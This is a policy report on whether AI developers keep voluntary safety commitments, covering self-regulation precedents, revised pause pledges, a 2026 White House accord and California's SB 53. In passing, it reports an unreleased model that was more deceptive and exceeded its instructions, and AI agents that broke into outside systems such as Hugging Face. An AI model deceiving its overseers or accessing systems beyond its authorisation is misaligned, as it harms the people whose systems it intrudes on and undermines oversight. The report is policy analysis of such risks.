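King and Lenox suggest that membership can act as a "smoke screen". When every firm displays the same badge, outsiders find it harder to tell good performers from poor ones, and the poor performers get some of the credit the others earned. A badge that nobody checks can therefore lower a poor performer's chance of being caught. The same could happen in AI if careful and careless developers all signed one pledge.

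Later research was less favourable still. In *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013) studied 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001 and estimated that membership in a programme raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by about 16 percent relative to comparable plants. Companies that join may already differ from those that don't, so they used a statistical method designed to separate the effect of joining from those differences.

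From 2005, the association required members to get certificates from outside auditors. The association, now called the American Chemistry Council, says about 1,200 member facilities undergo such audits. Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019) used data on 821 plants from 1996 to 2010 and found that the requirement had no statistically discernible effect on emissions on average. This suggests that audits alone may not make voluntary AI commitments effective. The likely explanation is that the auditors, like those for ISO/IEC 42001, certified management systems rather than emissions. But Potoski and Prakash's results for ISO 14001 show that this kind of certification can work.

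King and Lenox contrast Responsible Care with a more successful programme in the American nuclear power industry. The industry's Institute of Nuclear Power Operations inspected members' plants and twice passed its assessment to the government's Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which ordered a shutdown in one case. The programme also involved fewer companies, and regulation limited competition between them. Frontier AI has few companies too, but they compete intensely, and no regulator backs their pledges in the same way.

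Regulators can influence whether a company keeps a voluntary commitment without explicitly threatening sanctions. In *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, Short and Toffel (2010) studied when US industrial sites subject to the Clean Air Act improved their compliance after committing to self-regulation, using data from 1993 to 2003. Sites were more likely to follow through if regulators watched them and their competitors closely, and if they had made the commitment without an explicit threat of sanctions.

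The finding about surveillance fits both the calculation and the game, since a company has less to fear from keeping its word when regulators are also watching its rivals. The finding about threats does not fit a purely self-interested company, which should comply better when the threat is bigger. Short and Toffel's explanation is that heavy-handed enforcement can undermine a company's own sense that it ought to comply. Companies that make a promise only to placate a regulator may also do the minimum needed to placate it. Short and Toffel also found that sites with a poor compliance record were much less likely to follow through, so self-regulation worked worst for the companies that most needed to improve. They conclude that self-regulation cannot replace conventional enforcement.

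### Does soft law prepare the way for legislation or delay it?

If voluntary commitments work best with a government behind them, it matters whether they make legislation more likely. Brookings' *Soft law as a complement to AI regulation* argues that voluntary rules can guide a new technology first, and that legislators can then write the proven ones into law. (Brookings discloses funding from Microsoft, Google and IBM.) The paper's example is the US communications regulator's decision to open more radio spectrum for an improved version of Wi-Fi. This is weak evidence for AI, because the regulator was helping an industry standard spread, not making companies do something they would have preferred to avoid.

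Cybersecurity is a better precedent. NIST published a voluntary Cybersecurity Framework in 2014, and Gutierrez and colleagues describe it as the foundation for binding requirements in several federal agencies. International AI policy followed a similar sequence. Governments endorsed non-binding principles in 2019, and by the end of 2020 a committee of the Council of Europe, the continent's main human rights organisation, had decided that existing rules were inadequate and a new legal framework was needed (Leslie, Burr and colleagues, 2021, *Artificial Intelligence, Human Rights, Democracy, and the Rule of Law*). The Council opened a treaty on AI for signature in 2024. This sequence does not prove that the principles led to the treaty, since public concern about AI could have produced both.

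The best evidence on this side is that recent laws reuse the content of company policies. California and New York now require developers of the most powerful models to publish and follow safety frameworks, which developers had invented voluntarily. Because the frameworks already existed, legislators had a working practice to regulate, and companies could hardly say that complying was impossible.

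Those who think soft law delays legislation point to companies' motives. The chemical association was originally set up to protect its members from harmful regulation, and Responsible Care was partly meant to improve the industry's image. A visible programme can persuade politicians that someone is already dealing with the problem, as the video-game industry's ratings did in the case Gutierrez recalls. The California and New York laws also support this view. Gallagher argues that legislators gave company frameworks legal force but left the companies to decide what the frameworks contain and to check their own compliance. On that view, soft law made legislation arrive sooner but in a weaker form.

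Thierer (2023), in *Flexible, Pro-Innovation Governance Strategies for Artificial Intelligence*, argues that strict legislation is not waiting to replace soft law, since major technology bills have failed in Congress even with wide support. He argues that voluntary standards and audits can govern AI in the absence of such legislation, and that consumer protection law and product recall powers still apply when developers break their promises. Thierer favours light regulation, but the failed bills are a difficulty for his opponents, who would need to show that a statute could have passed in order to show that soft law delayed it. His evidence has a similar weakness, because industry promises may be one reason the bills failed.

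The evidence does not settle whether voluntary schemes help or delay legislation, and the answer probably differs from case to case. Legislators can use a scheme's published results to see which rules are workable and who is ignoring them, but a scheme that only reassures them gives them a reason to wait.

If the commitment delayed a law, the developer would also have less reason to keep it. Suppose 12 of the loss of 30 in the earlier calculation came from the risk that a scandal would lead to regulation. If politicians drop the subject because of the pledge, the loss falls to 18. Even with a detection chance of 0.5, the expected loss is then 9, which is less than the 10 that the test costs, so the developer no longer has a reason to run it.

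### Hermle and Leicht's prediction

In July 2024, Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht predicted that companies' safety policies "can and will easily be discarded once they become inconvenient". As Gallagher summarises their reasoning, the investors and computing providers that pay for billion-dollar training runs will not tolerate commitments that reduce their returns, so even a company founded to make AI safe has to behave like any other business if it wants to keep building the most advanced models. Hermle and Leicht also warned that politicians might mistake these policies for adequate regulation.

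One argument is that developers have less reason to keep a voluntary commitment as AI becomes more valuable, because they lose more by delaying while the penalty for breaking a promise stays about the same. Anthropic provided an example of this in February 2026, when it dropped its commitment to pause unilaterally and Kaplan explained the decision by pointing to competitors.

The penalty could grow, however, because more capable models can also do more damage, which gives customers, insurers and governments more reason to punish a developer that neglects safety. Investors could lose heavily from a disaster as well as from a delay. The prediction is most convincing for promises that require a large sacrifice, that only one company has made and that the company can rewrite alone. It is less convincing for commitments that require little, such as publishing test results, and for those that all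 the leading developers keep and can see one another keeping.

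## Whether AI developers have kept their voluntary commitments

Leading AI developers now have a long enough record to test Hermle and Leicht's prediction. Since 2023, they have signed three sets of commitments brokered by governments, and many have also published their own safety frameworks. They have kept some of these promises, missed deadlines for others and rewritten several of the most demanding ones.

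### Five kinds of failure

AI developers can fall short in at least five ways, only some of which break a commitment, but critics often describe any disappointing conduct as a broken promise.

| Failure | What the developer does | Does it break the commitment? |
|---|---|---|
| Not signing | Never makes the promise | No |
| Not doing what it promised | Signs, then does not act | Yes |
| Doing it late | Acts after the promised date | Yes, if the promise had a date |
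| Rewriting the promise | Changes the text before it has to comply | Not if the developer reserved the right to revise its own policy |
| Symbolic compliance | Produces the document or procedure without changing its conduct | Often only in spirit |

"Break" here has its everyday meaning, since no court enforces these commitments as such. Suppose the developer in the invented kidney example had pledged to publish its test plan by 1 March. Publishing on 1 April would break the pledge. But if the developer changed the pledge on 28 February to "when practicable" and never published, it would arguably not have broken the pledge, although the patients' group would be much worse off.

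Who received the promise also matters. A company can normally amend a policy it wrote itself, but editing its website does not release it from a promise it made to a government alongside other companies.

Counting broken promises also makes companies that never made any look better than they should. The Chinese developer DeepSeek, for example, signed neither the 2023 nor the 2024 commitments described below, so it could not break them.

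### The 2023 White House commitments

In July 2023, the Biden administration announced eight voluntary commitments by seven companies: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Eight more companies signed that September, and Apple became the sixteenth in July 2024. The White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New AI Actions and Receives Additional Major Voluntary Commitment* (2024) called the commitments "cornerstones of responsible AI innovation".

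The companies promised to test their models for dangerous abilities, share information about risks, protect their model weights, and reward outsiders who report flaws. They also promised to help people recognise AI-generated sound and images, publish reports on what their models can and cannot do, study risks to society, and apply AI to problems such as climate change and cancer. (Weights are the numbers a model learns in training. Anyone who steals them can run the model without the developer's safeguards.)

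In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each taken word for word from the original text. They gave a company a point for an indicator if evidence the company had published by the end of 2024 was enough to show that it had done what the indicator described.

| Company | Score (%) |
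|---|---|
| OpenAI | 83 |
| Anthropic | 80 |
| Google | 77 |
| Microsoft | 73 |
| Amazon, Meta | 67 |
| IBM | 53 |
| Nvidia, Salesforce | 50 |
| Cohere | 43 |
| Adobe, Inflection, Palantir, Scale AI, Stability AI | 37 |
| Apple | 13 |

The average score was a little over 50 percent. Apple had signed only five months before the cut-off, but the second group of signatories had more than 15 months and still averaged 45 percent, compared with 69 percent for the first group.

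Companies did worst on protecting model weights, with an average score of 17 percent. (The paper also gives a figure of 22.9 percent, but the company scores it reports average 17.) Eleven of the 16 companies scored zero, and none got full marks. Anthropic was the only one that disclosed a programme for detecting theft by its own staff.

A zero in this study means the researchers found no adequate public evidence, not that the company did nothing. Only one of the eight commitments, on public reporting, required companies to publish anything, and a company has good reason not to describe its defences in detail. Wang and colleagues accept this, but point out that each indicator on weights was met by at least one company. The others could probably have said more without helping anyone steal their weights. Some of the companies with a zero also develop few models of their own, so the commitment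 may not have suited them.

The scores can also be too generous. Fourteen companies got full marks for labelling AI-generated sound and images, many of them because they made no models that produce either. Meta got its point for child protection because it worked with two child-safety organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some child abuse. The researchers gave credit for constructive steps even when a company's other conduct worked against them.

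Two researchers separately scored every company on every indicator and agreed on 76 percent of the 480 scores. They attribute much of the disagreement to vague wording, such as the promise to "advance privacy". If two people who had studied the text closely disagreed this often, a company accused of breaking a commitment would usually have a defence.

The July 2023 version of the commitments applied only to models more powerful overall than any then on the market, which would have exempted a company that stayed slightly behind the leaders. The September version instead compared models with the company's own most advanced model.

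The study cannot show whether the commitments changed anyone's behaviour. Every company reported on its models' capabilities, as it would probably have done anyway to attract customers. No company met the indicator on helping citizens understand AI, and only OpenAI and Anthropic had arrangements to share non-public information about risks with the government. Wang and colleagues suggest that, six months after signing, companies should report what they did about each commitment, so that outsiders can see what changed. The White House had not set up such a procedure, and nobody was responsible for checking.

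### The 2024 Seoul commitments

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies made a more specific promise to publish safety frameworks for severe risks in time for the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. Each framework was to set thresholds beyond which a risk would be intolerable and explain how the company would stay below them. The companies also promised not to develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep its risks below the thresholds. The signatories included companies from the United States, China, South Korea, France and the United Arab Emirates, and four more companies joined later.

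*Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) lists 12 companies with published policies in December 2025, ten months after the deadline, which leaves eight of the 20 signatories without one. In July 2026, the Future of Life Institute was still urging two of the original signatories, France's Mistral and China's Z.ai (formerly Zhipu), to publish a full framework (*AI Safety Index*, 2026). These companies clearly broke their commitment, because they promised a document by a certain date and did not produce it.

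The published frameworks did not all contain what the signatories had promised. Nine of the 12 set thresholds for dangerous capabilities, nine included conditions for halting a model's deployment, and eight included conditions for halting its development. The framework from Cohere, a Canadian company, had neither kind of halting condition. It concentrated on more familiar dangers, such as malware and discriminatory outputs, although signatories had agreed in Seoul to say what they would do about severe risks. A company can reasonably argue that the more familiar dangers are the ones its business customers face.

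Researchers have also scored the 12 frameworks against 65 weighted criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria cover how a company identifies risks, analyses them, reduces them and assigns responsibility for them. Anthropic scored highest with 34 percent and Cohere lowest with 8 percent. The median was 18 percent.

These scores measure the quality of the frameworks, not whether companies kept to them. Low scores are not surprising for a practice that began in 2023, since aviation has had decades to develop its methods. But a company that adopted the best practices already found across the frameworks would have scored 54 percent, so much of the shortfall was avoidable. The researchers also found many commitments too vague for anyone to predict what a company would do or check afterwards whether it had kept them. A developer with such a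 framework can still meet the Seoul commitment to publish one, but outsiders can hold it to very little.

### Late and missing documents in 2025

Elon Musk's company xAI is the clearest case of lateness. It published a draft framework in time for the Paris summit, but the draft applied only to future models not yet in development. The company said it would release a revised version within three months, but it missed that deadline in May 2025 and published the new framework in August. In July it had also released Grok 4, then its most capable model, without a system card. Safety researchers at rival companies criticised this publicly, and xAI published a card about six weeks after the release.

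Whether Google kept its commitments is more debatable. It made Gemini 2.5 Pro available to the public in March 2025 and published a short model card, similar to a system card, about three weeks later. Google explained that the first release was experimental. That August, 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter accusing Google DeepMind of violating the Seoul commitments, which Google denied. The Seoul commitments promise public transparency and the 2023 commitments required reports on significant new models, but neither set says how soon after a release a company must report. Google therefore missed no stated deadline, but the model card came too late for anyone who wanted to object before the public began using the model.

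OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April 2025 without a system card, saying that it was not a frontier model. That may well have been correct under the 2023 commitments, which covered only models more powerful than the company's existing best. But OpenAI made that judgement itself, much as New York employers decide for themselves whether the city's audit law covers their hiring software.

The absence of these documents mattered, even though they might not have revealed any danger. The companies had offered this kind of reporting as a reason to trust them without a law, and reporting is much easier than halting a model.

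### How pledges to pause changed

The most expensive promise a developer can make is to stop. The table compares earlier and later versions of three companies' policies.

| Company | Earlier policy | Later policy |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2023: pause training of more powerful models if safety measures cannot keep up, with an exception for extreme emergencies | February 2026: delay development if Anthropic believes that it leads the race and that the risk of catastrophe is significant |
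| OpenAI | 2023: do not release a model rated above "medium" risk after safeguards, or continue developing one rated above "high" | April 2025: safeguards still required, but OpenAI may adjust them if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable ones |
| Google DeepMind | 2024: if a model reaches a warning threshold before safeguards are ready, put it on hold or take other precautions | February 2025: adoption of the safeguards may depend on whether other developers adopt similar ones |

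Anthropic gave reasons for its change besides the competitive pressure Kaplan had cited. In the new policy, it argues that if careful developers paused, the least careful ones would set the pace, and the careful ones would lose the ability to do useful safety research. Anthropic also said that testing methods had left it unclear whether some models had crossed a threshold, that governments had not adopted the regulation it had hoped for, and that no company could meet the strictest security requirements alone. It now lists what it will do alone separately from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It replaced the old pledge with promises of regular risk reports, a public plan for improving safety, and efforts to match or exceed its competitors' precautions.

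Some of these reasons are stronger than others. If nobody can yet build defences against the most capable state hackers, a company that promised to have them ready before its next model has promised, perhaps without realising it, to stop indefinitely. The argument about competitors explains less of what changed, because Anthropic also had competitors in 2023. Any developer that thinks it is more careful than its rivals can make that argument, and outsiders cannot tell whether the company believes it or is using it as a respectable excuse to protect its revenue.

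The change was also less sudden than it looked. From October 2024, a footnote to Anthropic's policy allowed it to lower its safeguards if another developer passed a dangerous threshold without equivalent protection. In May 2025, the company narrowed the security standard for its next tier of models, which no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders. Eight days later it released Claude Opus 4, the first model to which it applied that standard. Anthropic recorded the amendment openly, but made it just before it would have had to meet the stricter requirement.

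Before relaxing a requirement under its own clause, OpenAI must confirm that the risks have really changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and judge that doing so will not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's. These conditions are better than an unrestricted right to follow a competitor, but OpenAI decides whether it has met them.

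Meta promised in its 2025 framework to "stop development" if a model reached the framework's critical threshold and Meta could not reduce the risk. By July 2026, the Future of Life Institute counted Meta, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind among the companies that had weakened or voided pledges to pause unilaterally.

Meanwhile, the same companies had become more willing to discuss a collective pause. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed having the option to slow or pause frontier development, and Google DeepMind's chief executive said he would support a pause. The Future of Life Institute notes that these statements depended on several well-funded developers in several countries, including the United States and China, stopping at once on terms that each could verify. No company can therefore break such a promise until all the others have agreed to it. The companies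 also did not say what would trigger a pause, what would end it or who would decide.

### The AI Safety Index

For the Future of Life Institute's July 2026 index, seven outside experts graded nine companies using evidence collected up to 3 June on 37 indicators in six areas. The table shows each company's overall grade and its grades in two of those areas, the quality of its safety framework and existential safety (its preparation for AI that could escape human control).

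| Company | Overall | Safety framework | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | B- | D+ |
| OpenAI | C | C+ | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | D |
| Meta | D+ | C- | F |
| Z.ai | D- | D- | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | D- | F |
| xAI | F | D | F |
| DeepSeek | F | F | F |
| Mistral | F | F | F |

The reviewers described the retreat from pause pledges as "moving goalposts" and argued that it had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". They wanted Anthropic to reverse its February change. They also objected that frameworks sometimes lacked numerical thresholds, truly independent audits or clear rules on who decides. For example, they wanted OpenAI to remove its leadership's power to overrule the company's internal safety advisory group. They also could not tell which body at Google DeepMind, if any, could halt a deployment without the executives' agreement.

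These grades assess safety practices, not whether companies kept their commitments. Anthropic ranked first even though it had dropped its best-known pledge, and DeepSeek, which had made no pledge, failed. Each reviewer also chose how to weight the indicators, so the second decimal place in the institute's underlying scores means little.

The choice of reviewers probably affected the grades. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* points out that the institute has long advocated aggressive action against catastrophic AI risk and that several panel members share its concerns. Mistral complained to Axios that the index penalises open models, which let customers add the safety controls they need. This is fair for some indicators, but it does not explain why Mistral had not published the framework it promised in Seoul. The finding that four companies changed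 their pledges depends much less on the reviewers' opinions than the grades do, because anyone can compare the old and new texts.

### The case for revising a policy openly

Developers never presented their frameworks as permanent. All 12 policies covered in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* provide for updates, usually because the company expects to learn more about the risks and how to test for them. A reader who understood this in 2023 or 2024 had no good reason to expect every threshold to stay the same.

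There are also practical arguments for letting companies revise their commitments. The first frameworks had to describe dangers that nobody had measured, so some of the guesses in them were bound to be wrong. A test that seemed demanding in 2023 might have become useless because every new model passed it. If a company could never withdraw a mistaken promise without disgrace, its lawyers would advise it to promise as little as possible. When a company revises a promise openly, customers, employees and governments at least know what it is committed to. It is harder to challenge a company that keeps an impressive pledge on its website and quietly finds that no model ever triggers it.

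Many revisions also strengthen a policy. Google DeepMind has added harmful manipulation and misalignment to the risks its framework covers, and the institute's reviewers credited Meta with describing in more detail how it identifies risks. A rule against revision would have prevented these improvements too.

But this defence works better for thresholds and test methods than for a pledge to pause, which is useful mainly because it binds the company when stopping becomes expensive. If the company can drop the pledge at that moment, people who relied on it, such as employees who joined because of it or legislators who saw less need for a law, cannot recover what they gave up, and publishing the new text does not help them much.

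A company's revision of a voluntary commitment is easier to defend if the company announces it months before any model is affected, explains which evidence has changed and invites comments first. A change made days before a release is harder to defend, as is one that replaces a condition outsiders can check with one that only the company's executives can judge. Anthropic's 2026 revision is well explained, but its new condition is hard to defend because only the company can say whether it believes it is leading. California law now requires large developers to follow their published frameworks, so keeping to them is no longer purely a moral question there, and a watchdog group has already accused OpenAI of breaking its own.

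### OpenAI's decision on GPT-6.1 Astra

The best evidence against Hermle and Leicht's prediction is that OpenAI cancelled the release of a finished model in September 2026. *OpenAI cancels new AI model after troubling behaviour in safety tests* (The News International, 2026), citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reports that the company had planned to launch GPT-6.1 Astra in October in ChatGPT and in Codex, its coding agent. The model was supposed to carry out more complex tasks with less human help. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that OpenAI confirmed on 28 September that it would not release the model because it "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety.

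Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, writes that the model had scored poorly on alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developer intends. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said Astra 6.1 was more prone to deception than earlier models and more likely to exceed its instructions while pursuing a task. Jackson thinks OpenAI deserves a fair amount of credit and notes that the company had also recently paused development of other models over similar concerns.

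Holding back the model was a sacrifice, because OpenAI had already paid to train it and competitors were still releasing theirs. No law or regulator required OpenAI to stop, and it could have released the model with a reassuring system card. Its decision suggests that it does not discard its standards whenever they become inconvenient.

It is less clear that OpenAI was keeping a public promise. Its published framework tracks biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement capabilities, but not deception or disregard for instructions. The decision seems to have rested mainly on the company's internal standards for alignment. Outsiders could not have cited those standards to demand the same result, and they would have struggled to prove a breach if OpenAI had relaxed them and launched on schedule.

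OpenAI also had commercial reasons for caution. Its agents had already broken into other organisations' systems, and it was facing a class-action lawsuit over the Hugging Face incident. Customers are unlikely to want an agent that deceives them or does things they have not authorised. The delay also did limited harm to OpenAI's business, since it released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. The decision is therefore good evidence that a developer will accept a delay to fix a fault that could hurt its own business, but weaker evidence that one would stop for months over a danger that fell mostly on other people.

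On 29 September, however, *The New York Times* reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that on the same day Sam Altman said OpenAI would postpone its stock-market listing until it could "make confident safety decisions". The company was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors at the time. OpenAI's management may well have ignored one warning and acted on another, particularly after the first proved right.

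Jackson's main objection is that a private company should not decide whether the public gets a potentially dangerous product. On this view, the outcome was good but depended on who was in charge. A different safety chief, or the same one under more pressure from a rival, could have made the opposite choice without having to explain it to anyone outside the company.

### The White House accord of September 2026

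The day after OpenAI's announcement, President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, which is now part of Musk's SpaceX. "Super intelligence" is the administration's new name for AI. Microsoft and Amazon, which had both signed the 2023 commitments, did not sign the accord.

Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, sets out its four commitments for companies that train and deploy frontier models:

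1. Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, including cyber, biological and chemical risks, and ensure that it does not hack or access systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
4. An independent committee of the board oversees the process, receives reports from the internal teams and the auditors, and makes sure that the company fixes what they find.

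The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop standards. The text says that turning these measures into law may eventually make sense, but it creates no legal requirements. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* reports that officials announced no way of enforcing the agreement. Trump called it "morally binding" and praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing". The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) reports that he also said he was considering a ten-person board to police AI safety, but did not say who would sit on it.

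Two of the signatories, Anthropic's Dario Amodei and Meta's Mark Zuckerberg, called the accord "a start". David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, was more satisfied and said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety, as Basu reports. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center told NPR that only legal liability, regulation and a change in the competitive race would reduce the risks.

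The accord had no dates until 3 December, when the companies met the administration's AI task force. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists what they agreed.

| Date | What each company should have done by then |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Set up its own team to watch over model safety, engaged an outside auditor, and published a dated plan for introducing technical controls |
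| 31 January 2027 | Adopted minimum standards for the controls, and tried to convene independent board members to check that it is following the accord |

The accord improves on the 2023 commitments in one respect, because it includes three layers of checking and they had no procedure for checking compliance. The new dates also make lateness easy to prove. The promise about board committees is softer than the others. The White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* commits the companies to having minimum standards by the end of January, but says only that they "will aim to" have a board committee meet by then. A company whose committee first meets in March could therefore still claim to have kept that promise.

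In their study of the earlier commitments, Wang and colleagues recommended that future ones be precise, suited to the companies signing them and open to public verification. The accord suits its signatories reasonably well, since most of them build frontier models. It is much less precise about substance than about dates. For instance, companies must ensure that models do not access systems in unintended ways, but the accord does not set an acceptable failure rate or a test. Each company will write its own minimum standards, so an auditor could confirm that a company's controls meet them even if they are low.

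Under the four commitments, the auditors' reports go to a committee of the company's own board. The company does not have to publish the reports, the standards or the auditor's name. Outsiders may therefore be able to confirm that a company has hired an auditor without learning what the auditor found.

As of early December 2026, the first deadline has not passed, so nobody can yet say whether the companies have kept the accord. It is also unknown which auditors they will choose, what access those auditors will get, or whether a company could dismiss one after a critical report. Stan notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. A company that signs a contract on 31 December will meet the first deadline even if the auditor has not yet seen a model.

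## Laws that make developers follow voluntary standards and their own policies

The White House accord sets no penalty for companies that break it. But there are five main ways legislators, courts and public buyers can attach legal consequences to standards and promises that began as voluntary.

| Route | Current example | Status in December 2026 | Who can enforce it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duty to follow one's own published policy | California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | State attorney general |
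| Presumption that meeting a standard meets the law | EU AI Act, for high-risk systems | Depends on standards due from late 2026 | National regulators |
| Legal defence for following a standard | Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act | In force since January 2026 | State attorney general, with the company raising the defence |
| Liability for misleading public statements | California's Unfair Competition Law | In force, with a case against OpenAI pending | Attorney general, some other public lawyers, and people who lost money |
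| Conditions in public contracts | US federal rules on buying language models | Issued December 2025 | The agency that buys the model |

### Five routes from soft law to hard law

Under SB 53 (the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act), a large developer writes its own policy on severe risks and breaks the law if it violates that policy. Brookings describes the Act as an attempt to turn years of voluntary corporate commitments into public accountability.

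The EU AI Act gives developers a legal incentive to follow voluntary standards. If a high-risk system meets a harmonised standard, regulators must presume that it meets the parts of the Act the standard covers. A developer can use another method but then has to justify it. CEN and CENELEC are writing their AI standards for this purpose, and their delays were one reason the EU moved to postpone duties originally due in August 2026.

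A legal presumption of compliance is only as good as the standard it relies on. *Incentives or Obligations?*, Fryc's analysis for the Future of Privacy Forum, describes a Washington State bill that would presume compliance if a company followed NIST's framework or ISO/IEC 42001, neither of which requires proof that a product is safe. In *Conformity Assessments and Post-market Monitoring*, Mökander, Axente and colleagues (2021) urged legislators to turn the vague concepts in the European Commission's proposed AI Act into verifiable criteria and to strengthen the safeguards where companies assess themselves.

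Texas's act bans certain uses of AI, such as systems intended to encourage self-harm, but offers companies a defence. A company can escape liability if it discovers its own violation through an internal review and substantially complies with NIST's guidance on generative AI or another recognised framework. Ignoring such frameworks is legal, but a company that does so loses this defence. Colorado's 2024 AI Act was the first to offer something similar, though Fryc notes that a state working group omitted outside standards from its proposed revision.

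American courts can give standards some force without a statute, because they often consider industry practice when deciding whether a company took reasonable care. If a patient in the invented kidney example received a dangerous dose and sued, the patient's lawyers could cite the public standard that the developer had ignored. But following a standard does not always protect a company. Fryc cites cases where it did not prevent punitive damages against a manufacturer, for instance because the manufacturer knew of a remaining danger and failed to warn anyone.

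Consumer-protection law can apply once a company uses a promise to reassure the public. California's Unfair Competition Law bans business practices likely to deceive people, and in November 2026 the state's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, used it to sue OpenAI over its statements about safety. Such lawsuits work best against specific claims, such as a company's claim that it monitored its tests around the clock, because a court can check whether they are true. A general claim that a company "takes safety seriously" is hard to disprove.

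Government agencies can make a voluntary practice binding by writing it into their purchase contracts. In December 2025, the US Office of Management and Budget told federal agencies to obtain certain documents when they buy large language models, including an acceptable-use policy and a model, system or data card. A system card that a developer publishes by choice elsewhere thus becomes a contractual obligation. The agency can enforce the contract, but outsiders generally cannot, and the terms reflect the buyer's priorities. These federal rules mainly aim to keep models politically neutral rather than to prevent catastrophes.

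Officials can also bargain for promises when a company needs their approval. When OpenAI restructured in 2025, the California Attorney General's Office negotiated concessions meant to ensure that "safety will be prioritized", according to its *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (2025).

### What SB 53 requires

SB 53 applies to frontier developers, meaning those that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. It imposes its heaviest duties on large frontier developers, whose annual revenue, combined with that of affiliated companies, exceeds $500 million. It does not apply to a start-up that builds software on someone else's model.

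The Act covers only catastrophic risk, which it defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve one of a few listed dangers, such as help with making a biological weapon, a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or a model that evades its developer's control. The dropped kidney trial would not qualify even if one of the largest developers had cancelled it, because doctors would give the wrong doses to one patient at a time.

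| Duty | Who has it | When | Who gets the information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, and follow it | Large frontier developers | Review every year, and publish major changes with reasons within 30 days | The public |
| Publish a transparency report on a new model | All frontier developers, with risk assessments from large ones | By the time of release | The public |
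| Summarise risks from using models internally | Large frontier developers | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule | California's Office of Emergency Services |
| Report critical safety incidents | All frontier developers | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger to life | The same office, or another suitable authority in an emergency |

The framework must cover ten subjects, including how the developer sets danger thresholds, which safeguards it applies, how it uses outside evaluators, how it protects model weights, and how it takes account of national and international standards. The developer decides where to put a threshold and what should happen when a model crosses it. It can also change these decisions and has 30 days afterward to explain why.

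Developers may redact published documents to protect trade secrets, security or public safety, but they must describe what kind of information they removed and why. They may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and large developers may not mislead people about whether they follow their frameworks. A statement made in good faith that was reasonable at the time is not a violation.

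The duty to report incidents is narrow. A loss of control counts as a critical safety incident if it causes death or injury. Otherwise, it counts only if the model deceived its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. OpenAI's agents injured nobody when they broke into Hugging Face, so it is debatable whether the Act required a report. These reports are exempt from California's public-records law, so Californians cannot request one to settle the question. The Office of Emergency Services will publish anonymised summaries from 2027.

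A large developer that violates the Act faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million, depending on the severity of the violation, and only the Attorney General can seek it. The law firm Steptoe notes that whistleblowers can sue over retaliation, and that the company has the burden of proof once they make an initial case. Nobody else has a private right to enforce the Act, so a campaign group that discovers a breach can only publicise it and hope that the Attorney General acts.

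### "Trust but verify"

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which preceded SB 53, proposed principles based on "trust but verify". *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report by the think tank Carnegie Endowment on putting SB 53 into practice, explains the reasoning. AI changes so quickly that an early law may entrench the wrong rules, while a late one may leave the public exposed to serious danger. SB 53 is meant to ease this dilemma by producing evidence. Companies know the most about their own models, so the state trusts them to design their own precautions and disclose the evidence behind them, while government bodies check their claims.

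So far, California has relied more on trusting developers than on verifying that they comply. ARI's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), from an advocacy group that wants stricter rules, objects that the law contains no systematic way to verify compliance, so enforcement depends on press reports, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions. An earlier draft of the bill would have required annual independent audits from 2030, but legislators removed the requirement. ARI also quotes Governor Gavin Newsom, who signed the Act, as saying that it "does a little, not enough".

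The Carnegie report acknowledges that California needs a stronger system for evaluating models and better information about serious incidents. It also says the state should prepare for AI that fully automates AI research, and that the choices of which companies to cover and how much detail to require in their frameworks will shape the results for years. Since working on the report, one writer has joined Anthropic and an adviser has joined OpenAI, while another writer has joined the state office that receives incident reports.

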